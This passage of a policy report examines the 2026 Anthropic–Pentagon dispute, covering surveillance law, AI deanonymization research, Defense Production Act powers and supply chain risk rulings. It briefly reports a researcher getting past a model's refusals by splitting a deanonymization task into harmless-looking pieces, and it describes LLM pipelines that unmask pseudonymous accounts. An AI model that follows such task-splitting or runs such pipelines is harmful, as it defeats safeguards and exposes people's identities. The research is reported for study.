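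Amodei also shares the Pentagon's concern about adversaries. He told Bloomberg that democracies must be able to defend themselves if China and Russia use AI to analyse intelligence and attack Taiwan or Ukraine. A rival's programme makes waiting more dangerous, and a country losing a war might reasonably accept a less reliable weapon, but neither pressure makes the weapon more accurate. A drone that misidentifies targets can hit the soldiers who launched it, and an enemy who discovers how to fool it can exploit the same weakness across a fleet.

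The Pentagon denies that it wants to use AI in the way Anthropic fears. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. In June an official told Bloomberg that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". If that is all the department intends, Anthropic's restriction would have limited it little in practice, and the dispute was mainly about who has the authority to set the limit.

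The department's own doctrine weakens the assurance. The June statement describes current technology, but the targeting doctrine says that completely autonomous systems may become necessary. "Human involvement" is also a loose standard, since a commander who launches a weapon and lets it choose its targets has been involved. Anthropic wanted a contract term that would still apply if the Pentagon changed its position, and the spokesman's statement did not provide that.

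## How AI changes domestic surveillance and what the law allows

Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans limits the scale of surveillance. It applies when an agency wants to examine everybody to find suspects, but it would not stop the agency from using Claude to investigate one suspected spy.

### From raw records to a list of names

An analyst who wants to profile a whole city starts with a year of phone-location records, which data brokers collect from apps and resell. The analyst's agency can add any other data it may lawfully obtain, such as public social-media posts, property registers or purchased browsing histories.

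Location records usually carry a device number instead of a name, so the analyst has to match the number to a person. A phone that spends every night at one house and every weekday at one school may well belong to a teacher who lives there, and a property register or staff page can supply the name. Earlier research cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) found that four points in space and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in mobile-phone datasets.

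A language model then summarises everything in each person's file. The teacher's summary might show that they attend a certain mosque, have debts and went to two protests in March. Finally, the model scores how closely each summary matches a description of the people the agency is looking for, and the analyst receives a list with the highest scores first.

Computers could already store such records, match those in neat tables and search text for keywords. But a person had to read the text to work out what someone meant, or to notice that two accounts with different names belonged to the same writer. Because readers were expensive, agencies reserved this work for people they already had some reason to suspect, which protected everyone else even where the law did not. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about phone locations, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated its earlier observation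 that following a suspect for a long time was once "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken".

Anthropic also feared that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. For example, if an analyst asked about one foreign suspect's contacts, a model with access to several databases might also assemble files on the contacts' families because they looked relevant. This concern, like the company's objection to autonomous weapons, is about reliability.

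### What it would cost to read everyone's file

Suppose an agency holds about 75,000 words of text, the length of a novel, on each of 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States. That is 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) per person, or 33 trillion in total. At $1 per million tokens, a model could read all of it for $33 million.

A person reading 250 words a minute would need five hours for each file, or 1.65 billion hours for the whole country. That is a year of full-time work for about 825,000 people. At $30 an hour, their wages would total almost $50 billion, about 1,500 times the cost of the model.

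The $33 million figure excludes the cost of the data, storage, matching and the summaries the model writes. A stronger model could also cost several times as much per token. On a classified network, the agency would need enough computers to read about a million tokens every second for a year. But even if these costs multiplied the bill by ten, $330 million would be a modest programme for a department that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The agency could also reduce the cost by having a cheap model discard files of little interest first.

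### How many innocent people it would flag

An AI system that reads everyone's file can still misjudge millions of people. Suppose that one in every 10,000 people is a real target, or 33,000 in a population of 330 million, and that the system correctly flags 99% of targets and clears 99% of everyone else. It would find 32,670 targets but also flag about 3.3 million innocent people, so only about one in a hundred people flagged would be a real target.

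The result depends heavily on how rare the targets are.

| Hypothetical search of 330 million people | People who fit | Accuracy | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare targets | 33,000 | 99% | 32,670 | 3.3 million | 1% |
| Rare targets, better system | 33,000 | 99.9% | 32,967 | 330,000 | 9% |
| A common political opinion | 33 million | 99% | 32.7 million | 3 million | 92% |

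Spending one hour on each of the first system's 3.3 million flags would occupy more than 1,600 investigators for a year. An agency could argue that a flag only starts an inquiry, but officials who lack that many investigators may be tempted to act on the flag alone, for instance by questioning someone at an airport or refusing a security clearance. They could run a second model over the flagged files, but it would use the same records and probably repeat many of the same mistakes.

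A system for identifying spies and terrorists would probably be less than 99% accurate, because there are few confirmed cases to test it on and spies and terrorists try to look ordinary.

This arithmetic makes mass surveillance ineffective only when the targets are rare. A government listing its critics would be looking for millions of people who often state their views openly, and more than nine in ten of the people it flagged could be actual critics. A system that identifies critics more effectively is also more dangerous.

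### Experiments on unmasking pseudonymous accounts

Researchers have recently measured one part of the process, matching anonymous text to a person. Lermen and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich and one at Anthropic, began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The researchers knew who these users were because all of them had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The team summarised each user's posts, used a model to strip out names, handles and personal links, and gave the remaining description to an AI agent that could search the web.

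The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people (67%). It gave a wrong name for 25 and mostly declined to guess for the rest, so about 90% of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so trying to name everyone in the country would cost at least $330 million. But an agency could spend $10,000 to $40,000 to try to unmask 10,000 accounts that had discussed a protest.

A second experiment ran in the opposite direction, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searching for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A language model summarised each account, and a search program picked the 100 accounts whose summaries were closest in meaning to each LinkedIn profile. One model chose the best candidate from these, and a stronger one rated its confidence in the match. The system made no guess when confidence was low.

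The system found 45.1% of the people when the threshold was set so that 99% of its guesses were right. An older method, which compares fixed attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages, found 0.1%. The similarity search without the final reading found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from using models to assess the shortlist, work a human investigator used to do. The researchers say the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would notice and mainly make the work cheaper.

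The system's success rate falls slowly as the number of accounts grows. Under a looser threshold, which required 90% of its guesses to be correct, it found 68% of people among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000. The researchers project about 27% among 100 million, a number far larger than any they tested.

These tests were easier than real surveillance. People who link their account to their own name have taken few precautions, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. In the LinkedIn experiment, the pool also always included the right account. In a harder test, a model had to match the same person's comments in different film forums on Reddit, using only the films discussed, and it found 2.8% of users at 99% precision. It did much better when people had written more. At 90% precision, the system found 3% of users who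 had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

The team also tested the agent on transcripts of interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent gave names for 11 of 33 scientists and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they could not fully verify them. Another researcher had earlier bypassed a model's refusals on the same transcripts by splitting the job into tasks that looked harmless.

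A government agency would have advantages that the researchers lacked, such as being able to check a suspected match against purchased location records. The experiments are therefore good evidence that AI has removed much of the labour from matching. They do not measure how accurately a model would then pick out dangerous people, and no public study appears to have tested a complete system of this kind on real purchased data.

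### The Fourth Amendment and phone locations

Under the Fourth Amendment, officials generally conduct a search when they intrude on something a person can reasonably expect to keep private, and a search in a criminal investigation usually requires a judge's warrant. For decades, government lawyers could rely on an exception called the third-party doctrine, which holds that people give up their constitutional claim to privacy in information they hand to a company, such as the numbers they dial.

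The Supreme Court narrowed that exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of a suspect's location records without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search. It reasoned that people carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. It also noted that companies hold these records on everyone, so police can reconstruct a person's past movements even if they didn't suspect that person at the time.

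Chatrie extended the rule on 29 June 2026. Police looking for a bank robber had obtained a warrant that made Google disclose which phones had been within 150 metres of the bank. They received anonymous data on 19 users, narrowed the list to nine and then obtained three names. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the police had conducted a search even though the data covered only a short period, and that users do not give up their privacy just because Google stores their movements. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable.

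Neither case settles what happens when an agency buys the records. In both cases, the police used legal power to make a company hand over data, whereas a broker sells it willingly. Government lawyers can argue that buying data available to any advertiser is not a search. Opponents can answer that the Court was concerned with what the records reveal, which is the same whether the agency buys them or demands them. The opponents' argument fits the reasoning of the two decisions better, but a court could still disagree because the agency bought the data instead of demanding it. The Court also wrote in Carpenter that it was not considering collection methods involving foreign affairs or national security.

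The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in a January 2021 memorandum that it did not read Carpenter as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercially available data for intelligence purposes. The agency was buying phone-location data that included devices in the United States. It kept the U.S. data separate and said that staff had received permission to search it five times in two and a half years. This use was much narrower than profiling a city, but the agency had set the limit itself.

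Chatrie gives critics of this position a stronger case than they had in 2021, but some still want Congress to act. Don Bell of The Constitution Project, a legal advocacy group, told CyberScoop that the ruling shows a need to outlaw warrantless purchases of such data.

### Foreign intelligence that includes Americans

American agencies also hold many messages from Americans that they collected while watching someone else. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows them to monitor non-Americans outside the United States without individual warrants and requires American communications companies to help, as Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) explains. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target emails someone in Ohio, the agency obtains that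 exchange too. Officials call this incidental collection, although it is predictable when agencies monitor hundreds of thousands of foreigners.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved another year of collection in March, so the programme can continue until March 2027. The government wants Congress to renew the law and says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the programme.

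The main dispute is over how the government may use messages after collecting them. The FBI may search the stored messages for an American's name without a warrant, and civil-liberties groups want to require one. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Congress that it would be a mistake to demand a separate warrant for information the government had already collected for intelligence purposes, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). A warrant takes time and evidence, which an analyst following an early lead may not have. But Baker's principle would also let an agency run an AI model on all the data it holds, regardless of how it obtained that data.

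The FBI's count of searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The count may be incomplete. The surveillance court reportedly found in March 2026 that analysts had used filters to narrow large sets of results to one American's messages, without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law requires for a search. The ruling was still secret in late October, more than a month after the deadline for publishing it, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The Justice Department was reportedly appealing. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, which is strongly critical of the programme, argues that the FBI, the CIA and the NSA all read Americans' messages this way without counting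 the searches.

A language model would make the problem with filters much larger. The statute defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve communications. An analyst who types in an American's name has clearly made a query. If the analyst tells a model to read every message and report anything suspicious, the instruction contains no name, but the model may still return a summary about a particular American. Government lawyers could argue that this was not a query about that person. The surveillance court's reported view of filters suggests the court might disagree.

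Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, covers much of the intelligence collection that the statute does not, especially abroad. The surveillance court does not approve this collection, and a president can amend the order without Congress. The order lets agencies collect, keep and share information about "US persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents, only under procedures that the attorney general has approved.

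### The Pentagon's rules on US persons

The Pentagon's intelligence agencies follow a 2016 manual, DoD Manual 5240.01. They may deliberately collect information about a US person only if they need it for an authorised mission and it falls into one of the manual's categories. They may not collect it solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech and peaceful protest. If they expect to gather a large amount of sensitive information about Americans, they must consider extra safeguards.

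One of the permitted categories is publicly available information, which the manual defines to include information that the public can obtain "by subscription or purchase". Under that definition, a year of a phone's location data can count as publicly available because a broker sells it.

The manual restrains analysts by requiring them to be able to name a mission and a need. However, it is the department's own document, and officials can revise it with the attorney general's approval. Its test for each collection is the purpose, and it sets no limit on how many Americans' records an agency may analyse.

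### A programme that might pass every test

Suppose the analyst's city has a naval base, and a Pentagon intelligence agency suspects that foreign spies are watching it. The agency does not know who the spies are, so it buys a year of location records for every phone in the city. A model compiles a profile of each resident and ranks the residents by how closely their movements resemble a spy's. The agency keeps the profiles of the top 500 and deletes the others.

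The purchase is not a search under the third-party doctrine and the Defense Intelligence Agency's reading of Carpenter. Section 702 does not apply because nobody has ordered a company to hand over foreigners' messages. Counterintelligence is an authorised mission under Executive Order 12333, and the purchased data fits the manual's definition of publicly available information. The agency is looking for spies, so it is not collecting the records solely to monitor protest or worship, but the profiles will still show who attends protests or religious services.

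The programme is only arguably lawful. A court might extend Chatrie to purchased records, for example, or the agency's own counsel might doubt that the agency needs every resident's records to find a few spies. Even if the programme is lawful, nearly everyone in the city would call it mass surveillance if they learned of it, because the agency examined where all of them sleep, work and pray without suspecting any of them individually.

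### The Pentagon's reply

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance is illegal.

The programme at the naval base shows why the legal claim in that reply is weak. If "mass surveillance" means only surveillance that the law already forbids, Parnell was right by definition, but an agency could run the programme without breaking his promise. If the term has its ordinary meaning, some mass surveillance is arguably legal. An "any lawful use" clause would let government lawyers approve the programme, whereas Anthropic's restriction would probably have prohibited it.

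The Pentagon may well be sincere about not wanting to profile Americans in bulk. No public evidence shows that it planned to use Claude for this, and it accepted a clause on purchased data in its amended contract with OpenAI, which it would have had little reason to do if it had such a project in mind. But Parnell's assurance, like the one he gave on autonomous weapons, does not bind the department if its plans change.

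Pentagon lawyers also had a reasonable objection to Anthropic's wording, because "mass" is vague. An agency might want to check which phones appeared near three different military bases in the same week. That search would cover data on thousands of innocent people but return only a handful of devices. Some officials would consider this ordinary counterintelligence and would not want to argue with a supplier about it. The two sides could have addressed this problem by writing examples or a numerical threshold into the contract. The claim that the law already forbids everything Anthropic feared does not resolve it, because that claim leaves open how to treat lawful searches.

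More than two dozen advocacy groups made a similar argument in a November letter to Congress about Section 702. According to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, they wrote that AI is making it "cheaper and easier than ever" to compile and analyse Americans' data, and that agencies should not use purchased data to get round the Fourth Amendment. These groups have opposed such surveillance for years, but the low price of having AI read a file supports their first point.

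### People who are not Americans

Anthropic's restriction protects only Americans. If the analyst bought location records for Toronto or Berlin instead, the restriction would not prevent Claude from profiling every resident.

American surveillance law draws a similar line between Americans and foreigners. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, written partly for readers in Asia, points out that the warrant requirement civil-liberties groups want would cover only Americans' communications, so an agency could still search a foreigner's messages without a warrant. Users abroad can limit what an American company can hand over by using end-to-end encryption, which keeps message contents from the provider, but the provider may still have records of when they connected and from which account.

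Domestic surveillance warrants a special rule because a government can arrest its own residents, tax them and take away their licences, and a ruling party that watches its opponents at home can damage the elections that might remove it. Spying on foreign governments and armies is also a normal part of national defence, and Anthropic wanted to support it. These are much weaker reasons to have no rule for surveillance of foreign civilians, such as a shopkeeper in Berlin who has no connection to any foreign army and cannot vote out the government that is watching.

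Microsoft bans mass surveillance of civilians of any nationality, and has enforced that ban against Israel's Unit 8200. Anthropic's restriction, by contrast, would not apply if an American agency used Claude to analyse millions of foreign civilians' phone calls.

It is also unclear which people inside the United States count as "Americans." A permanent resident is a US person under the surveillance rules, but a student on a visa generally is not. Section 702 does not allow agencies to target either while they are in the country. A purchased file of phone locations does not show anyone's citizenship, so an agency that wanted to exclude Americans from a search of Chicago would first have to identify the phones' owners.

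## What a government can do when a developer refuses

If an AI developer will not lift a restriction, a government can stop buying from it, make others stop, or force it to supply the product. Trump and Hegseth attempted or threatened all three in the last week of February 2026. The table ranks the measures by how much the developer could lose.

| Measure, mildest first | What the developer loses | Use against Anthropic |
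|---|---|---|
| Buying from a rival | Future sales to one customer | Agreements with OpenAI, xAI, Google and others |
| Ending the contract | Remaining income from existing work | Threatened in February |
| Barring the product from military systems | Military sales, direct and through contractors | Two designations, signed 3 March |
| Ordering every agency to stop | All federal sales | Trump's post of 27 February |
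| Barring contractors from any dealings | Private customers and suppliers that also work for the military | Hegseth's post of 27 February |
| Compelling supply | The choice of whether and on what terms to sell | Threatened on 24 February, then apparently dropped |

### Changing suppliers and ending contracts

A government needs no special power to choose another supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the Pentagon may pick whichever AI vendor it likes, and the court's orders against the wider sanctions did not restrict that choice.

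Ending an existing contract is a little harsher. Federal contracts normally let an agency terminate for convenience, paying for the work done so far but not for the profit the supplier expected from the rest. Anthropic's direct agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. The government's lawyers later pointed out that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. Judge Lin attributed this to her preliminary injunction of 26 March.

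An agency that also wants to exclude a supplier from future work can normally seek to debar it. The agency has to give the company notice and a chance to respond, and it needs a cause, such as fraud or a serious failure to perform. Refusing to sell on the buyer's terms would be an unusual cause. Once a company is debarred, other contractors may not give it subcontracts worth more than $45,000 without a compelling reason, but they can still buy its off-the-shelf commercial products.

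### Barring Claude from military systems

A supply chain risk designation under Section 3252 applies to national-security systems, which include the military's intelligence systems, the systems it uses to command its forces, and those built into weapons. It also bars contractors from building the product into these systems. If a company's missile-warning software used Claude to summarise sensor reports, the company would have to replace Claude there but could still use it to answer its own customers' emails.

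In March, the Justice Department also conceded in the California case that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national-security system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The Justice Department added that the Pentagon could forbid this use only under some other authority. The concession is hard to reconcile with the fear that Anthropic might sabotage its model, because a sabotaged model could also write faulty code.

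The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, had already gone further in her removal order. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that she gave companies 180 days to stop using all Anthropic products on work related to Pentagon contracts.

### Orders to agencies and contractors

Trump's order applied even to agencies with no military role, and many cut off access to Claude within hours or days despite the six-month phase-out. The Department of Health and Human Services had given Claude to all its staff in December but told them that Friday it was disabling the service, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise Claude. GSA removed Claude from its catalogue, then restored it on 3 April after Judge Lin's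 injunction.

Anthropic probably lost little immediate income from civilian agencies, since it had offered them Claude for $1 per agency for a year. It would have lost more later, when agencies that had come to rely on Claude might have started paying full price.

Hegseth's order threatened far more money. Taken literally, his ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic meant that a company selling boots to the Army could not use Claude to run its website. Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and rents it computing power, would have had to choose between Anthropic and its own military contracts.

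The government later conceded that no statute authorised such a broad ban. Contractors still had reason to obey it, because the Pentagon can quietly decline to give a company new work. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Capital Brief quotes an investor who said that most of their firm's portfolio companies were involved in large defence contracts and read the requirements very strictly. Microsoft's lawyers studied the formal designation and concluded that the company could keep offering Claude to everyone except the Pentagon, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says*. A start-up that depends on one military contract would take a greater risk by relying on such a narrow reading.

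### What the Defense Production Act can require

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) covers several separate powers the act gives the president. The most commonly used is the priority order, which a company must fill before its other orders. If Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone, it would have to process the Pentagon's requests first. A priority order would not have settled the dispute, because the Pentagon already had Claude and objected to the terms.

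The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government rationed copper and aluminium this way during the Korean War, and the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since Korea. Courts have therefore had few chances to define its limits.

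President Biden had already applied the Act to AI. His order, since rescinded, used a separate information-gathering power to make developers report on their training, safety tests and model weights. This makes it harder to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, but reporting on a model is a much lighter duty than supplying it on the government's terms.

### Forcing a change of contract terms

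Hegseth most likely wanted Claude without the two restrictions. The government could argue that this is the same product, with the same weights, sold on different terms, and that the allocation power expressly covers conditions. Anthropic could reply that its usage policy is part of the service and that it never sells Claude without one. A regulation under the Act gives Anthropic some support, because it normally lets a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale". However, the Commerce Department can direct otherwise.

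Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. The facts about Claude Gov tend to favour the government too. Its usage policy does not affect how the model answers, and Anthropic had already relaxed that policy for the Pentagon, so it would be hard to persuade a judge that deleting two more restrictions creates a different product.

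### Forcing a developer to retrain its model

An order to retrain Claude would have a weaker legal basis, because Anthropic would have to make something it does not yet sell. Some federal agencies believe the Act allows such orders, but Baker argues that Congress would have needed to authorise them clearly. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine supports his view, since it makes judges sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from ambiguous wording. So does a regulation that by default lets companies reject orders for items they do not supply.

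The government's best reply is that the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology. It could add that Anthropic already trains special models for national-security customers, so another version would be less of a departure than for a company with a single product.

Forced retraining also raises a free-speech problem. If a developer's decisions about how its model answers count as editorial choices, like a newspaper's choice of articles, an order to change them could compel the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression. Several justices questioned how far that principle extends, and courts have not settled whether it covers training a language model.

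Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers writing for the firm Jones Walker, wrote that Hegseth's threat was probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. They described it as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety architecture. That description goes further than the known facts, because Hegseth threatened to obtain Claude without the restrictions, and those restrictions were terms in a contract.

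### The threat and the supply chain label

The Act carries criminal penalties, so Bullock expects a company facing an order to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend it. A government can therefore gain from the threat even if it might lose the case. Some experts called this use of the Act unprecedented, according to Courthouse News' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*. Anthropic still refused, and Lawfare reported that by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the supply chain designation and the government-wide ban. Congress had then extended the Act only through September 2026, so any threat after that would depend on its renewal.

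In a single meeting, Hegseth threatened both to compel Anthropic's help and to declare the company a supply chain risk. Compelling help implies that the military needs Claude, while declaring a supply chain risk implies that Claude endangers the military. Both can be true, just as an air force might depend on the only maker of an engine and also suspect that spies have infiltrated the factory.

If officials really believed that Anthropic might secretly poison a future model, they would have tried to secure the training process. An order under the Defense Production Act would have left the company in charge of training Claude, with a new grievance against the government. For officials with that fear, forcing Anthropic to train a model would have been reckless. The two threats make more sense as alternative ways to get the company to sign.

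### Compelled help in other cases

In 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple, at the FBI's request, to write software that would disable an iPhone's defences against repeated guesses at the passcode. The phone had been used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting of December 2015, and investigators could not unlock it. Apple fought the order, and the FBI withdrew its request in March 2016 after an outside party unlocked the phone, so no higher court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

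The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. A court can use it to require reasonable technical help with a search warrant, but the law does not expressly let courts make a company create a product. In a similar case in New York, a magistrate judge refused the government's request because it sought "authority that Congress chose not to confer". Rozenshtein notes that the Defense Production Act would give the government a firmer basis, because Congress wrote it to compel production. The demand on Apple was also narrower in one respect, since the FBI wanted to open a particular phone, whereas the military could use a retrained Claude in any number of operations.

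Britain has a law written for demands of this kind, but it covers only communications. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a telecommunications company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help carry out warrants. This can include the ability to remove encryption the company itself applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company generally may not reveal that it exists. Officials still need separate authority, such as a warrant, to read anyone's messages.

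In February 2025, after the press reported that Britain had served such a notice on Apple, the company stopped offering its strongest encryption for cloud backups to new British users. If a chatbot provider counts as a telecommunications company, a notice might help officials obtain its users' conversations. It could not require a developer to supply a model for weapons or drop a usage policy.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is much vaguer. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law. Anyone who obstructs that work risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. The law does not list the kinds of help that agencies may demand, and no judge has to approve each demand. On a broad reading, an agency could make a Chinese developer hand over its users' data or adapt a model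 for surveillance. The duty covers only intelligence work, so it would not by itself oblige a company to build autonomous weapons. A developer could argue that a demand was not "in accordance with the law", but it would have far less chance than Anthropic of beating its government in court.

### Removing Claude during a war

The United States attacked Iran the day after Trump and Hegseth announced their bans. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the military was using Claude to support its operations there when the formal designation took effect. The six-month phase-out allowed this, but the Pentagon had to replace Claude while using it in combat.

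Davies's order set a 180-day deadline for removal and covered key systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. Only she could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative. The district court dates the order 5 March and CBS News dates it 6 March, so the deadline fell on 1 or 2 September.

On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving the Iran operations to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Palantir's Maven system contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude. Another model may respond differently to the same instructions, so engineers must retest each workflow and rewrite the ones that fail.

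Emil Michael was optimistic on 10 September, after the deadline had passed. He said that about 90% of the work had moved off Anthropic, that the Maven work had done so "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October an official told the BBC that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". A spokesperson told MeriTalk the same (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

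The BBC's other sources contradict Michael's account of Maven. In the BBC story, which MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, several people said the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. Several of these sources were anonymous, and Michael had an interest in reporting progress. Palantir may have replaced Claude in Maven's main functions while some units kept older workflows. No public evidence settles the matter, but the Pentagon missed its own deadline on either account.

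Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay shows such systems are "not just plug and play". The Pentagon does not appear to have published the cost of the migration. Michael acknowledged that relying on one model, whoever made it, had been a mistake. He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster, but he offered no test results.

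Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, so this is not a fair comparison of models.

### The Mythos talks

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government were seeking Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. On 7 April Anthropic announced a project to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, such as finding software flaws before attackers do. It had briefed senior officials beforehand and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos, and Anthropic described the talks as productive and constructive.

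The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports from around that time indicating that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, whose Section 4713 designation of Anthropic was still in force. Davies could have granted an exemption, but the government gave the court no evidence explaining why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, throughout the dispute.

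A government can reasonably accept some risk from a product that helps it defend its networks. It could also have tested Mythos and confined it to certain tasks. But it could have controlled Claude case by case too, which would have been much less drastic than a government-wide ban.

The administration remained divided. On 3 September, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was standing by the blacklist despite remarks by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Trump then met Amodei twice at the White House in the week before the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude, according to *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, TVN24's Polish report on the BBC's findings. Anthropic's technological lead evidently gave it some bargaining power with the White House even as the Pentagon dropped it as a supplier.

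### What the sanctions cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of sanctions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". These were the company's own forecasts, but the government did not rebut them. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract had already switched to a rival model for its Food and Drug Administration work.

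Anthropic nevertheless kept growing. On the day the ultimatum expired, Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) described it as a $380 billion company. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic had suffered little, citing its higher valuation and reports from April and June that its revenue was growing.

Judge Lin gave the government's growth figures little weight because they described a period after she had suspended most of the sanctions. The figures cannot show what would have happened if Hegseth's contractor ban had stayed in force, or how much faster Anthropic might have grown without the dispute. The growth does suggest that a company that sells mainly to private businesses could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts would have had much more reason to sign.

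## What the courts decided about the supply chain risk label

Hegseth signed two supply chain risk labels against Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin in California threw out the one under Section 3252, while the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the one under Section 4713. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it for their other work.

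### The two statutes

Congress wrote Section 3252 into the defence authorisation act for 2011 because it feared that a globalised technology industry exposed the Pentagon's networks to attack. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites 2012 Pentagon instructions that described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Section 4713 followed in 2018 and applies to all federal procurement, according to Lee and colleagues.

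| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The Pentagon | The head of any executive agency |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that source might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Feared effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" |
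| What it protects | National-security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required in advance by the statute | Notice and 30 days to respond, which an agency can postpone in urgent cases |
| Reviewing court | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |

Under both statutes, the agency must also determine that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

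An American company with no hostile intent is a "person" but hardly an "adversary". "Subvert" suggests undermining something, usually in secret, whereas "manipulate" can mean secret tampering or a deliberate design choice. A supplier that hid a switch in a military radio to disable it in wartime would meet both definitions. If the supplier openly built the radio to refuse certain frequencies, it might meet only the definition in Section 4713.

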